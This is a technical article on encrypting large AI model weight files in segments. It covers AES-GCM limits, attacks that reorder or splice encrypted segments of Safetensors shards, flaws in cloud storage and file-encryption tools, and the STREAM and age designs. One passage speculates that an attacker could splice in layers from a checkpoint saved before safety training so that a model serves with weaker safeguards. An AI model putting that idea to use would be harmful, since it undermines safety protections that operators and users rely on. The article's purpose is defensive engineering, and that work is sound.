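Preuß Mattsson's position shifted in early 2025. In January, in the thread *NIST requests public comments on Rijndael-256* (Dworkin and Preuß Mattsson, 2024), he complained that NIST's rules let the work needed to distinguish AES-GCM from random data fall to about 2^64, while TLS and QUIC keep it at 2^93.5. In February, after calculating how little information such an attack yields, he called the TLS and QUIC limits far stricter than necessary and asked NIST to adopt ANSSI's. In March, Ericsson proposed capping the maximum message length times the number of messages at about 2^63 bytes, which is ANSSI's limit expressed in bytes.

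In the same comments, Ericsson asks NIST to forbid random nonces under a fixed key and argues that standards shouldn't treat all attacks on confidentiality as equally serious. At ANSSI's limit, a distinguishing attack reveals less than a thousandth of a bit. A nonce collision between two messages of maximum length reveals the XOR of 2^39 bits of plaintext, and usually H as well. So a 2^-33 chance of a collision is much worse than the same chance of being distinguishable.

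Ericsson is right about the difference in severity, and that difference is a good reason to set a stricter target for collisions than for total data. It's less clear whether it justifies a ban. A key that encrypts a million segments with random nonces has a collision chance of about 2^-57, which few people would worry about. The danger comes from using a key for years without counting the encryption calls.

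The dispute over total data matters less for weight files than it might appear from the table. A 2 TB archive fits under one key at every limit listed except the two strictest, and using a fresh key for each file takes so little effort that there is little reason to approach the generous limits.

### Deriving a fresh key for each message

Some applications need more than 2^32 random nonces under one key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) says that participants at two workshops described the cap as a significant problem. One remedy it considers is to keep AES-GCM as it is and derive a new key for every message. In the general form that Ericsson describes, the software

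1. picks a random value E and a nonce N,
2. derives a message key K′ from the long-term key K and E, and
3. encrypts the message with AES-GCM under K′ and N.

It stores E and N with the ciphertext, so that anyone who holds K can derive K′ again.

XAES-256-GCM, by Filippo Valsorda, takes a 24-byte nonce. The first 12 bytes serve as E and the other 12 as the ordinary AES-GCM nonce. Two AES calls under K produce the two halves of the 256-bit message key. A third call, which doesn't depend on the nonce, computes a constant that the software can reuse.

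DNDK-GCM (Double Nonce Derive Key), by Shay Gueron, instead uses all 24 bytes to derive a key for each message and gives AES-GCM a fixed nonce. The fixed nonce is safe because each derived key should encrypt only one message. Ericsson counts six extra AES calls per message, which is noticeable for a short network packet but trivial for a 1 MiB segment that already needs more than 65,000. DNDK-GCM can also add key commitment, which prevents a ciphertext from decrypting validly under two different keys.

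In both designs, harm is possible only if all 192 random bits repeat, so the collision chance falls from q^2/2^97 to about q^2/2^193. At NIST's tolerance of 2^-32, that allows more than 2^80 messages.

Derived keys also raise the limit on total data, because the long-term key processes only a couple of blocks per message. By the formulas above, XAES-256-GCM with 1 MiB messages can encrypt about 10 PB before the advantage reaches 2^-60, compared with 390 GB when one key encrypts everything directly.

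XAES-256-GCM has the same maximum message length as AES-GCM, because step 3 is ordinary AES-GCM. Anyone using it to encrypt a 2 TB archive still has to split the archive.

### NIST's revision and wGCM

The other remedy in NIST's call is a cipher with larger blocks. AES is a restricted version of Rijndael, an older cipher that also allows 256-bit blocks. NIST plans to standardize the 256-bit-block version as Rijndael-256, and in its second call, of June 2026, it proposes a mode named wGCM to go with it.

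wGCM would use a 192-bit nonce and a 64-bit block counter. With 2^64 random nonces per key, the chance of a collision would be at most 2^-64, and NIST asks whether 2^64 calls would be enough. The larger counter and 32-byte blocks would raise the maximum message length from 64 GiB to hundreds of exabytes, unless NIST sets a lower limit. The limit on total data would also more or less disappear, because repeated 256-bit blocks become likely only after about 2^128 blocks.

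The risk of forgery is harder to reduce. Ericsson warned in 2025 that a larger block counter would raise the chance of forgery because it permits longer messages. NIST is considering tags of up to 256 bits to support larger data limits, and asks which hash function should produce them. One option is a version of GHASH that works on 256-bit blocks. The other is to run two copies of the existing GHASH with independent keys, which would be faster but would need much tighter limits on message length, total data and the number of calls.

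Ericsson would rather not extend GCM to new ciphers and recommends GCM-SST, a variant with a stronger tag. *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)* (Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson, 2026) describes how the mode adds a second authentication key and derives both keys afresh for every nonce, so that a successful forgery helps an attacker far less with the next one.

Comments on NIST's second call closed on 31 July 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a draft since. Even if wGCM becomes a standard, weight files will still need segments, because at 1 GB per second a reader would wait more than half an hour to check the tag of a 2 TB message.

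### If AES is weaker than assumed

All these bounds assume that AES looks like a random permutation to anyone without the key. If someone found a serious weakness in AES, the bounds would no longer guarantee security, however little data had been encrypted under each key.

No public finding from October to early December 2026 affects AES or GCM. US agencies did announce that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The examples in the NSA's guidance, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), are all public-key algorithms, which AES is not. However, officials have not said which algorithms are affected, so they have not explicitly cleared AES.

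## What goes wrong when a file is simply cut into encrypted pieces

The simplest way past the 64 GiB limit is to cut the file into segments and encrypt each one in its own AES-GCM call. One of the 5 GB shards, for example, could be cut into 1 MiB segments. For each segment, the software picks a random 12-byte nonce, encrypts the segment under the shard's key, and writes the nonce, ciphertext and tag to disk as one record. A full record is 1,048,604 bytes. The shard becomes 4,769 records, the last of them short, and grows by 134 KB.

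Naive segmentation, which encrypts each piece of the file separately, avoids both the length limit and the long wait for a single tag. But each tag covers only its own segment. A valid tag shows that someone with the key encrypted exactly those bytes, but not where the segment belongs, which file it came from, or how many segments the file should have. Hoang and Shen (2020), in *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library*, warn against calling GCM directly on each segment because an attacker can drop or reorder segments without being detected.

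### Six ways to change the file

An attacker can't change a byte in any of the records R₀ to R₄₇₆₈ without invalidating that record's tag. But the attacker can move whole records around without the key, and can find them easily because they all have the same length.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the reader gets | Missing binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: drop everything after R₃₀₀₀ | Write access to the storage | A shorter file that seems to end normally | End of the file |
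| Deletion: remove R₅ | Write access | A shorter file, with all later data 1 MiB too early | Position |
| Duplication: insert a second R₅, or copy R₅ over R₉ | Write access | A longer file, or one of the right length with a piece repeated | Position |
| Reordering: exchange R₅ and R₉ | Write access | A file of the right length with two pieces in the wrong places | Position |
| Splicing: replace R₅ with a record from another file | Another file under the same key | A file of the right length with a foreign piece in it | File identity |
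| Restoring: replace R₅ with an older R₅ | A saved copy of an earlier version under the same key | A mixture of two versions | Version |

In all six cases every tag that the reader checks is valid, so the decryption code reports success.

An attacker can truncate the file undetected only between chunks, because a partial chunk fails its authentication check. ImperialViolet's *Encrypting streams* (2014) listed dropped and reordered chunks as risks of cutting up a file, and sketched a format that marks the last chunk. It still warned against piping the decrypted output straight into the archive program tar, because tar may have unpacked an incomplete set of files by the time the reader detects that the end is missing. The 2 TB archive would have the same problem if a machine unpacked it while downloading it.

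An attacker's options for splicing depend on how widely the developer reuses keys. If all 400 shards use one key, the attacker has 1.9 million records to choose from, plus those of any other checkpoint encrypted under that key. If each shard has its own key, a record from another shard fails its tag check. Separate keys don't prevent truncation or reordering, though, because an attacker can do either within a single file.

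A training job that saves to the same path every few hours under the same key gives an attacker many old versions to restore. The encrypter can protect against both splicing and restored segments by picking a new random identifier each time it writes a file and authenticating that identifier with every segment. Segments from last week's file then fail authentication because their identifier is different. An attacker can still restore the complete old file, because all its segments share one identifier. To detect that, the reader has to know from another source which version is current.

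### A swap that Safetensors accepts

Suppose a shard's header is 4,096 bytes long, including the 8-byte length field, and the first two tensors after it are weight matrices A and B from different layers. Both have shape [8192, 8192] and 2-byte weights, so each is exactly 128 MiB. The header gives their offsets as [0, 134217728] and [134217728, 268435456].

The segment in R₁₀ starts 10 MiB into the file, which is byte 10,481,664 of matrix A after subtracting the header. The segment in R₁₃₈ starts 138 MiB into the file, which is byte 10,481,664 of matrix B after subtracting the header and all of A. The two segments therefore hold corresponding parts of two matrices with the same shape.

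The attacker swaps the 1,048,604 bytes at offset 10,486,040 of the encrypted file with those at offset 144,707,352. The nonces and tags move with their ciphertexts, so both records still decrypt. A and B have now exchanged 524,288 weights, which is 64 rows' worth, or 0.8% of each matrix. The swap doesn't split any number, because both segments start at the same point within a row. The header and the file length are unchanged, and the file loads without an error.

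An attacker can use the same trick to swap 99% of the two matrices by exchanging R₁ to R₁₂₇ with R₁₂₉ to R₂₅₅. The attacker leaves R₀ alone because it contains the header, and R₁₂₈ because it contains the end of A and the start of B. To find the right records, the attacker needs only the segment size and the tensor layout, which is often public.

The Safetensors parser catches some of the six attacks because it requires the last tensor to end exactly where the file ends. Truncation, deletion and an inserted duplicate therefore produce an error. The parser misses every attack that keeps the length the same: a duplicate copied over another record, a swap, a splice, or a segment replaced with an older version.

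If an attacker replaces R₀ with a record full of weights, the parser reads the first four weights as the header length, gets an absurdly large number and stops. But an attacker can succeed by swapping only the R₀ records of two shards, if the shards are encrypted under the same key, have headers of the same length and contain equally shaped tensors from different layers. Each shard then gets the other's tensor names, and a loader that relies on those names puts nearly 10 GB of weights into the wrong layers.

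Hugging Face added the length check in April 2023, after the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in March. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the library didn't compare the tensor offsets with the size of the file. A file that was too short crashed the program when it tried to read a missing tensor. A file with extra data at the end loaded normally, so an attacker could append a second model in another format and make two programs load different models from the same file. The current reference code rejects both kinds of file.

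Dahlgren and colleagues also pointed out that the library accepts even infinities and NaN values. Hugging Face responded by documenting this behaviour. That seems reasonable for a file format, because a parser cannot check whether the weights are correct.

### What altered weights do to a model

If the shard fails to load, the attacker has caused an outage, which someone who controls the storage could already do by deleting the shard. This failure may be harder to diagnose, though, because an operator who sees a parser fail on data that passed every tag check will probably suspect a bug.

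A shard that loads with the wrong weights is worse than one that fails to load. How much the model's behaviour changes depends on which pieces the attacker moved. The closest evidence comes from experiments with whole layers.

*No Free Swap* (2026) compares two ways of disturbing a language model: swapping two of its layers, and replacing one of them with a copy of the other. For every pair of layers in every model tested, the swap disturbed the model no more than the replacement did. The difference was largest in deep, well-trained models with rotary position embeddings, which most current large models use to encode word order. So an attacker who wants the damage to go unnoticed would probably do better to swap layers than to duplicate them. These results don't predict the effect of exchanging 64 rows between two matrices, which is a different kind of change.

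Splicing in layers from a related checkpoint can leave a model that works well. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combined layers from two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one tuned on mathematics and the other on another language. On school mathematics problems in Swahili, the combined models scored 32.4 on average, compared with 29.3 for models made by averaging the two sets of weights. In Japanese, the combined models scored 38.5 and the averaged models 38.7.

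*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) applies the idea to safety training, swapping layers and smaller modules to improve safety across languages. An attacker could presumably do the reverse by splicing layers from a checkpoint saved before safety training into the finished model, if both are in the same storage under the same key. The operator would then serve a fluent model with weaker safeguards, and a quick benchmark after loading might look normal. This is speculation, but the splice needs only matching tensor layouts, which two checkpoints of one model usually have.

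Such an attacker would have to replace enough of the right layers. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second* (2024) used layer swapping to find where models store memorised training examples that have wrong labels. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, swapping a single layer left the memorised answers intact, while swapping all 24 erased them all. When only a few layers were swapped, the middle ones had the most effect, although this varied by task. A behaviour that depends on many layers may well survive if only a few are replaced.

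None of the six attacks reveals the weights by itself. The attacker moves ciphertext they can't read, each record still uses its own nonce, and the plaintext appears only on the reader's machine.

Cutting a file into encrypted pieces can also expose its contents if the attacker can see some of what the reader decrypts. gocryptfs' *Threat Model*, the security documentation of an encrypted file system for Linux, describes an attacker who can rewrite all the ciphertext and has access to one decrypted folder. The attacker moves every encrypted folder into that one and reads the contents. The same could happen to weights if a developer used one key for both private checkpoints and models awaiting public release. An attacker could splice private segments into a release file, wait for the publishing job to decrypt it, and download the result. Taylor Hornby's 2017 audit of gocryptfs, on defuse.ca,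 also found at least one case in which imperfect integrity protection led to a loss of confidentiality.

### Half-measures

Developers who notice the problem often add one check and stop there. Three additions are especially tempting.

The encrypter can use each segment's number as its nonce instead of a random value. A reader that expects nonce 5 for segment 5 will reject any other segment in that place, so it detects reordering, duplication and deletion from the middle. It doesn't detect truncation, because the remaining segments all have the right numbers.

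This also helps only if the reader computes the nonce itself. If it uses the number stored in the record, an attacker can move that number along with the segment. The Rust encryption library dcrypt-symmetric had this flaw. According to RustSec's *Streaming AEAD does not authenticate stream structure*, an advisory from August 2026, every version before 2.0.0 used the counters, lengths and end markers in the stream without authenticating them. An attacker could omit, replay or reorder segments, or cut the stream short and have the reader report a normal end. An attacker could also write a huge length into a record, causing the reader to reserve nearly 4 GiB of memory.

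Counter nonces are dangerous when several files share a key, because they repeat if every shard starts counting at zero. Repeated nonces may let an attacker read the weights, which can be worse than the rearranging that random nonces allow under naive segmentation. Adding a random prefix to the counter, different for each file, avoids the repeats if the prefix is long enough. It also stops splicing if the reader takes the prefix once from the file's header and uses it for every segment.

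The encrypter can start the file with a length field that gives the number of segments or bytes. Unless an authentication tag covers this field, the attacker can shorten the file and edit the field to match. The file size that a storage service reports is also unreliable, because the attacker controls the service.

An authenticated length helps only if the decryption software checks it every time. The current OpenPGP standard for encrypted messages encrypts data in chunks and adds a final tag that authenticates the total number of bytes. According to Keyfactor's *CVE summaries*, Bouncy Castle, a widely used Java encryption library, verified this tag only if the last chunk was shorter than the others. If the last chunk was full, the library reported a normal end without checking the tag.

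An attacker could always create this case by removing whole chunks from the end of a long file, which left a full chunk last. If the attacker also removed the final tag and corrected the packet length, which no tag covered, the library accepted the truncated file as authentic. A separate function meant to report whether the data had passed verification always returned true.

The bug affected the main Java version from 1.74 until 1.85 was released on 28 July 2026 (Coopersmith, *Bouncy Castle 1.85 release fixes 32 CVEs*, 2026). Lutra Security's *OpenPGP AEAD decryption skips final tag on chunk-aligned data* (2026) credits the discovery to Alex Gaynor, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Ordinary tests would not have found it, because an unaltered file decrypts correctly whether or not the library checks the final tag. To catch the bug, a test has to remove chunks and confirm that decryption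 fails.

Many download pages list a SHA-256 hash next to each file. A hash of the encrypted shard catches accidental damage, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can write to the same storage. SHA-256 needs no key, so the attacker can change the shard, compute its new hash, and replace the old one.

A hash of the plaintext is harder to replace, because the attacker can't compute it for a rearranged shard without knowing the weights. But they can restore an old shard together with its old hash. The hash also lets anyone who sees it check whether the private shard is identical to one from a public model. With either kind of hash, the reader has to wait for the last byte before checking the data, which segments were meant to avoid. Hashes are useful when the reader gets them from a place the attacker can't write to, or when a signature or secret key protects them.

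### Cloud storage services

Commercial storage services have made these mistakes. In *End-to-End Encrypted Cloud Storage in the Wild* (2024), Hofmann and Truong analysed five services that encrypt files on the user's device: Sync, pCloud, Icedrive, Seafile and Tresorit. Together the five had more than 22 million users. Hofmann and Truong assumed an attacker who controls the provider's servers, which is close to the attacker considered here. They found severe flaws in every service except Tresorit, and in three of them the server could remove parts of a file without the user's software detecting it.

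Seafile and Icedrive are the plainest examples of the problem. Both cut files into chunks and encrypt each chunk separately, but they don't authenticate the list of chunks, so the server can reorder or remove them. They are also weaker than naive segmentation with AES-GCM because they use CBC, an older encryption mode without authentication tags, which lets the server tamper with data inside a chunk as well.

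The flaw in pCloud is more instructive, because its designers had thought about the structure of the file. pCloud cuts a file into sectors of 4,096 bytes, mixes the sector's number into the encryption, and computes a tag for each sector. It then builds a Merkle tree, a hierarchy in which each node is a keyed hash of up to 128 tags from the layer below, ending in a single top node. Changing or moving any sector would change the top node.

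However, any branch of such a tree is itself a complete and valid tree, and pCloud doesn't mark the real top. The server can send one branch with the sectors under it, and the software decrypts them without an error. A node two layers above the sector tags covers 128 × 128 sectors, or 64 MiB, so the server could present the first 64 MiB of a 5 GB shard as the whole file. Including the file's total length in the top node's hash would have prevented this.

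Icedrive decided not to address the findings. Seafile promised to fix a flaw that made passwords easier to guess, but replied that the integrity of stored files was outside the scope of its design. Sync and pCloud had not answered by early September 2024, more than four months after Hofmann and Truong first wrote to them. Hofmann and Truong recommend authenticating the whole chunk structure and including a unique file ID as associated data.

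### File-encryption tools

Open-source tools tend to do better, though several leave the end of the file unprotected. gocryptfs encrypts files in 4 KiB blocks and ties each block to its file and its offset, so an attacker can't reorder blocks or splice them in from another file. According to its documentation, someone who can write to the storage can still truncate a file at any 4 KiB boundary or replace a block with an earlier version of itself.

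An attacker can also turn any block into zeros, because gocryptfs supports sparse files, in which long runs of zeros take up no disk space. A 4 KiB block holds 2,048 16-bit weights, so the attacker could set chosen parts of a matrix to zero without the key. The Safetensors parser would not report an error, because the file's length stays the same.

Cryptomator, a popular program for encrypting cloud folders, uses AES-GCM on chunks of 32 KiB. According to Cryptomator's *Vault Cryptography*, each chunk's associated data contains the chunk number and the random nonce from the file's header, so decryption fails if chunks are reordered or moved between files. The format doesn't mark the last chunk, and an encrypted header field that used to hold the file size now holds a fixed value. From this description, a file that loses its last few chunks should still decrypt without an error.

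The encryption feature of rclone, a tool for copying files to and from cloud storage, has a similar layout. According to a post on the project's forum, *Crypt Documentation error?*, a 1 MiB file becomes a 32-byte header followed by 16 chunks of 65,552 bytes, each including a 16-byte authenticator. There is no trailer. The code in Debian's *cipher.go* defines an error for a file that ends partway through a chunk's authenticator. But if an attacker removes exactly the last 65,552 bytes, what remains has the same form as a genuine file of 960 KiB.

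CryFS, another encrypted file system, goes further than the others by giving each block a version number and recording these numbers on the user's own machine, out of the storage provider's reach. This lets it detect blocks that have been deleted, reordered or rolled back to an earlier version. The protection depends on that local record, so a newly started inference server that has never seen the files would presumably have nothing to compare them with.

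File systems don't mark the last block of a file because programs constantly append to files, and with an end marker every append would mean encrypting the old last block again as well as the new one. A checkpoint doesn't have this problem, because the training job writes it once, from start to finish, and knows which segment is the last.

Adding a marker to a checkpoint that has already been naively segmented doesn't repair it. As RustSec notes about the old dcrypt-symmetric format, existing ciphertext contains no proof that it is complete or in the right order. Before re-encrypting such a file in a better format, the developer should compare the decrypted weights with a trusted copy, or with a hash stored where the attacker could not change it.

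## STREAM: binding each segment to its place

STREAM encrypts a long file in segments so that each segment decrypts only in its own place in its own file. Hoang and colleagues introduced it in 2015. Like naive segmentation, it makes one ordinary AEAD call per segment, but its nonce encodes a prefix unique to the file, the segment's number, and a flag that is 1 for the last segment and 0 for all others.

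### The construction

Hoang and colleagues do not specify the layout of the nonce. For a cipher with 15-byte nonces, they suggest 8 bytes for the prefix, 6 for the segment number and 1 for the flag. AES-GCM's nonce has only 12 bytes. The Rust implementation *StreamBE32*, documented on docs.rs, uses the last 5 bytes for a 4-byte counter and the flag, which leaves 7 for the prefix.

With that layout, and leaving out associated data, encryption and decryption look like this (‖ joins two strings):

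```
encrypt(K, plaintext):
    P ← a 7-byte prefix never used before under K
    write P
    cut the plaintext into segments M[0] to M[m−1]
    if m > 2^32: stop with an error
    for i = 0 to m−1:
        last ← 1 if i = m−1, otherwise 0
        nonce ← P ‖ i as 4 bytes ‖ last as 1 byte
        write AES-GCM-Encrypt(K, nonce, M[i])

decrypt(K, file):
    read P
    i ← 0
    repeat:
        read the next encrypted segment C
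        last ← 1 if the file ends after C, otherwise 0
        nonce ← P ‖ i as 4 bytes ‖ last as 1 byte
        M ← AES-GCM-Decrypt(K, nonce, C)
        if M = FAIL: stop with an error
        output M
        i ← i + 1
    until last = 1
```

Splitting a 5 GB shard into 1 MiB segments gives segments 0 to 4,768. If the shard's prefix is `3fa1085c92d74e`, segment 5 has the nonce `3fa1085c92d74e 00000005 00` and the last segment has `3fa1085c92d74e 000012a0 01`. The file stores the prefix once and no other part of any nonce. The shard therefore grows by 76 KB, compared with 134 KB if every segment stored its own random nonce.

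The encrypter could instead put the segment's position in the associated data. ImperialViolet (2015) illustrates this by encrypting the five letters of "hello" separately, with the numbers 0 to 4 as associated data. Netflix used a similar design for streaming films. Hoang and colleagues point out that STREAM needs one fewer cipher call per segment than Netflix's method, but a 1 MiB segment needs 65,536 calls, so the saving hardly matters. A better reason to put the position in the nonce is that no two segments of one file can then share a nonce.

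### Why a misplaced segment fails

The decrypter calculates each nonce from the prefix and from where it is in the file. If an attacker has moved a segment, the calculated nonce differs from the one used for encryption:

| Attack | Nonce at encryption | Nonce the reader calculates | Part that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation after segment 3,000 | P, 3000, 0 | P, 3000, 1 | Flag |
| Reordering: segment 9 in place of segment 5 | P, 9, 0 | P, 5, 0 | Counter |
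| Deletion of segment 5, so that segment 6 takes its place | P, 6, 0 | P, 5, 0 | Counter |
| Splicing: segment 5 of another file | Q, 5, 0 | P, 5, 0 | Prefix |
| Extra data after the last segment | P, 4768, 1 | P, 4768, 0 | Flag |

If an attacker moves an AES-GCM segment without changing it, authentication always fails. The segment's GHASH value stays the same, but its new position has a different nonce, which always gives a different mask M and therefore a different tag. An attacker who also alters the segment is attempting an ordinary forgery.

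The attacker can edit the prefix at the start of the file. Changing it from P to Q would make the spliced segment valid, but every genuine segment would then fail authentication.

Replacing a single segment with an old version of it fails for the same reason as splicing, as long as the encrypter picks a new prefix each time it saves the file.

### What an attacker can still do

STREAM doesn't stop an attacker from restoring a complete old file encrypted under the same key, because the old file includes its prefix. If the 400 shards share a key, the attacker can also swap two complete shards.

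Associated data can prevent the exchange if it includes the shard's name. Hoang and colleagues note that a stream needs this name only in its first segment, because the prefix ties the other segments to it. That works for a film played from the beginning, but a weight loader that reads a tensor directly from the middle of a shard never checks the first segment. For weight files, every segment's associated data should therefore include the name.

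STREAM also can't protect a program that relies on the data before the last segment has been verified. If an attacker truncates the 2 TB archive, a program that unpacks it as it arrives still writes out almost everything before the cut. The program has to treat this output as provisional until the last segment passes its check.

### The definition it replaced

STREAM came out of a dispute about what security *online* encryption can provide. An encryption scheme is online if it writes ciphertext while still reading plaintext, using a fixed amount of memory. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a security definition for such schemes, which Hoang and colleagues call OAE1. It was meant to preserve security even when nonces repeat, apart from revealing when two messages begin with the same blocks. Hoang and colleagues counted 17 first-round candidates in the CAESAR competition that claimed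 this kind of security or a variant of it.

Revealing that two messages begin the same way can be enough to expose the rest. Suppose an attacker can choose P and have P ‖ S encrypted, with S secret and the same nonce used each time. The cipher works in blocks of 16 bytes.

1. The attacker picks a P of 15 bytes, so the first block consists of P and the first byte of S.
2. They request the encryption of P followed by each of the 256 possible bytes, and see which one gives the same first ciphertext block. That byte is the first byte of S.
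3. They choose a P of 14 bytes and repeat the search for the second byte of S, and so on.

The attack takes about 256 encryptions per secret byte, whatever the block size, because the attacker can always make a block contain only one unknown byte. Hoang and colleagues adapted it from BEAST, a 2011 attack on encrypted web traffic. People who encrypt weights seldom give an attacker this kind of access, but a general-purpose definition has to cover uses where the attacker has it.

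Hoang and colleagues also object that OAE1 lets the cipher's designer fix the block size. The right size depends on how much memory the user has and how long they can wait, which the designer can't know.

### OAE2 and nOAE

The replacement definition, OAE2, describes the best security an online scheme can offer. The user decides where to cut the plaintext. The encrypter must output each encrypted segment before it sees the next, and every segment grows by the same number of bits to make room for authentication. Apart from these constraints, an encrypted segment should look like the output of a random function, with a separate function for each combination of nonce, associated data, earlier segments and last-segment flag. A decrypter returns only the segments before the first failure.

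For example, suppose the four segments (A, B, C, D) encrypt to (U, V, X, Y). With the same nonce, (A, B, C) should encrypt to (U, V, Z), where Z differs from X because C is now the last segment. An attacker who has seen (U, V, X, Y) therefore can't pass off (U, V, X) as a complete message.

Even OAE2 doesn't make repeated nonces safe. The byte-by-byte attack works on it too, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that no online scheme can meaningfully tolerate nonce reuse. They therefore define a simpler goal, *nOAE*, which makes the same demands but applies only if the encrypter never uses a nonce for two different streams. If it does, nOAE guarantees nothing. They consider this the basic goal for online encryption, and it is the one that STREAM meets. (In these definitions, "nonce" means the value chosen once per stream, which is the prefix P in the pseudocode.)

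### Why STREAM is as secure as its cipher

Hoang and colleagues prove that anyone who can break STREAM can break the underlying AEAD cipher with at least the same advantage, in about the same time.

The encrypter never repeats a prefix, and no two segments in a file have the same number, so the cipher never receives the same nonce twice. As long as nonces don't repeat, each output of a secure AEAD cipher looks like random bytes. STREAM's ciphertext consists only of these outputs, so it also looks random, which keeps the file's contents confidential.

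The integrity argument starts with a perfect cipher, which rejects every combination of nonce, associated data and ciphertext that the encrypter didn't produce. If an attacker submits a file with prefix P, its first segment can pass only if the encrypter produced it with the nonce (P, 0, 0), which the encrypter used for exactly one segment. The same is true of each later segment and its nonce, so the only complete file with prefix P that passes is the original. An attacker who forges a file when STREAM uses a real cipher has therefore found a way to tell that cipher from the perfect one, which is what it means to break an AEAD.

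STREAM therefore does not change the cipher's own bounds. The bound on total data limits an attacker's advantage to about 2^-72 for a 5 GB shard with its own AES-GCM key, and to about 2^-55 for the 2 TB archive under one key.

In the nOAE definition, the encrypter processes each stream's segments in order, but STREAM's mechanics don't require this. The interface on docs.rs takes the position and the last-segment flag as arguments, so a program can process any segment at any time. FLOE, a later construction, has a proof that covers out-of-order encryption.

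### CHAIN, the sequential alternative

Hoang and colleagues also designed CHAIN, which achieves the stronger OAE2. The encrypter computes each segment's nonce by XORing the beginning of the previous plaintext segment with the beginning of its ciphertext. A constant in the associated data distinguishes first, middle and last segments.

To decrypt segment 4,000, a reader first needs the plaintext of segment 3,999, which needs segment 3,998, and so on back to the start. CHAIN therefore prevents a reader from fetching a single tensor and several processor cores from decrypting one file in parallel. To achieve OAE2, it also needs a cipher that resists nonce reuse. Its only benefit is some protection if a nonce repeats, which doesn't justify these restrictions for weight files because a developer can avoid repeats in other ways.

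One variant takes the next nonce from the previous ciphertext alone, which Hoang and colleagues consider secure when the tags are long. A reader could then start in the middle of the file, but it couldn't tell its position there, because an attacker could move a segment together with the one before it.

The 2015 conference version of CHAIN was flawed, despite its published proof. It used the same constant for first and middle segments, so an attacker could start a new message in the state that an old one had reached after its first segment. If the remaining plaintext was the same, so was the ciphertext, which OAE2 forbids. The 2018 revision corrects both the scheme and the proof.

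### Seven bytes are too few for random prefixes

The 4-byte counter in AES-GCM's layout allows 2^32 segments, far more than a checkpoint needs. The prefix is the weak point. It has 56 bits, so if the software picks it at random for each of f files under one key, the chance that two files get the same prefix is about

f^2 / 2^57

| Chance of a repeated prefix | Files under one key | Checkpoints of 400 shards |
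|---|---|---|
| 2^-32 (NIST's tolerance for repeated nonces) | 5,793 | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 380,000 | 950 |
| 1% | 38 million | 95,000 |
| 50% | 316 million | 790,000 |

A collision becomes likely only after hundreds of millions of files, but NIST's limit allows a much smaller chance of one. A training job that saved a 400-shard checkpoint every hour under one key would exceed that limit during the fifteenth checkpoint, on its first day. After a year, it would have written 3.5 million files, and the chance of a collision would be about 1 in 12,000.

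Naive segmentation is better in this one respect. With a random 12-byte nonce for every 1 MiB segment, NIST's cap of 2^32 calls allows about 2,250 checkpoints, and a nonce collision would directly expose only one pair of segments. When two STREAM files share a prefix, segments at the same position have the same nonce throughout both files, so an attacker gets the XOR of two whole shards, as well as the GHASH key H.

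This problem arises when a developer uses STREAM with one long-lived key and a random prefix. It isn't really a flaw in STREAM, because Hoang and colleagues expected a key to serve one stream, or at most a few.

There are several ways to avoid it:

- The software can count prefixes up instead of choosing them at random. That gives 2^56 files per key, but it takes the same bookkeeping as any nonce counter.
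- A format can shorten the counter. Every byte moved from the counter to the prefix multiplies the permitted number of files by 16. A 2-byte counter still covers 68.7 GB in 1 MiB segments and leaves a 9-byte prefix, enough for about 3,700 checkpoints at NIST's tolerance.
- A cipher with a 24-byte nonce, such as XAES-256-GCM, leaves 19 bytes for the prefix. At the same tolerance that allows more than 2^60 files.
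- Each file can have its own key, and then the prefix hardly matters.

A separate key per file seems the most robust choice because it needs no coordination between machines and spreads the data over more keys. Tink, Google's encryption library, derives a key for each file and also keeps the 7-byte random prefix. Together, these give 184 bits of collision resistance, according to Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)*.

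### age: a new key and no prefix

The file-encryption tool age drops the prefix altogether. Its specification, published by the cryptography project C2SP, describes the format as a variant of STREAM. Encryption works as follows:

1. The software generates a random 128-bit *file key*, which it must never use for another file.
2. It encrypts the file key for each intended recipient, using their public key or a passphrase, and stores the results in a header. An authentication code made with the file key protects the header.
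3. It generates a random 16-byte value and derives a 256-bit *payload key* from that value and the file key.
4. It cuts the file into chunks of 64 KiB and encrypts each with ChaCha20-Poly1305 under the payload key. The 12-byte nonce is an 11-byte counter, starting at zero, followed by the last-chunk flag.

All age files use the same sequence of nonces, which is safe because the payload keys differ. The random value in step 3 also makes it harder to attack many files at once, since an attacker who guesses a file key has to derive a separate payload key to test the guess on each file.

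A 5 GB shard becomes 76,294 chunks and grows by 1.2 MB, or 0.024%. The last chunk may be shorter than 64 KiB, but it can't be empty unless the whole file is. It can therefore be full-sized, so its length isn't always enough to identify it. The age code in Debian's *stream.go* first tries to decrypt a full-sized chunk with the flag at 0 and, if that fails, tries again with the flag at 1.

C2SP requires a reader to report an error if the file ends before a valid last chunk. A reader may jump to any chunk, but if it finds its position by counting back from the end of the file, it must first verify the last chunk. Otherwise an attacker could truncate the file and shift every position the reader calculates. Software may not change part of an encrypted file in place, because that would reuse a nonce. It has to encrypt the whole file again with a new random value.

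The age chunk format doesn't prove who encrypted a file, because anyone who knows a recipient's public key can encrypt a file to it. An attacker with write access to the storage could therefore replace a weight shard with their own age file, and every check would pass. A developer who uses public keys also needs a signature or some other proof of who made the file. The format offers no choice of cipher, so it doesn't suit organisations that have to use AES. The project is still active, and pkg.go.dev's *age* (2026) lists version 1.3.2, from 29 August 2026, with support for post-quantum keys.

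### secretstream: strictly in order

The encryption library libsodium has a streaming function named secretstream, which links its chunks much as CHAIN does. libsodium's *Encrypted streams and file encryption* gives the algorithm. Each stream starts with a random 24-byte header. The first 16 bytes and the long-term key K produce a key for this stream, and the other 8 bytes become a starting value n. The software encrypts each chunk with ChaCha20-Poly1305, using a 4-byte counter followed by n as the nonce. It then updates n with the first 8 bytes of the chunk's authentication tag:

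n ← n ⊕ tag[0..8]

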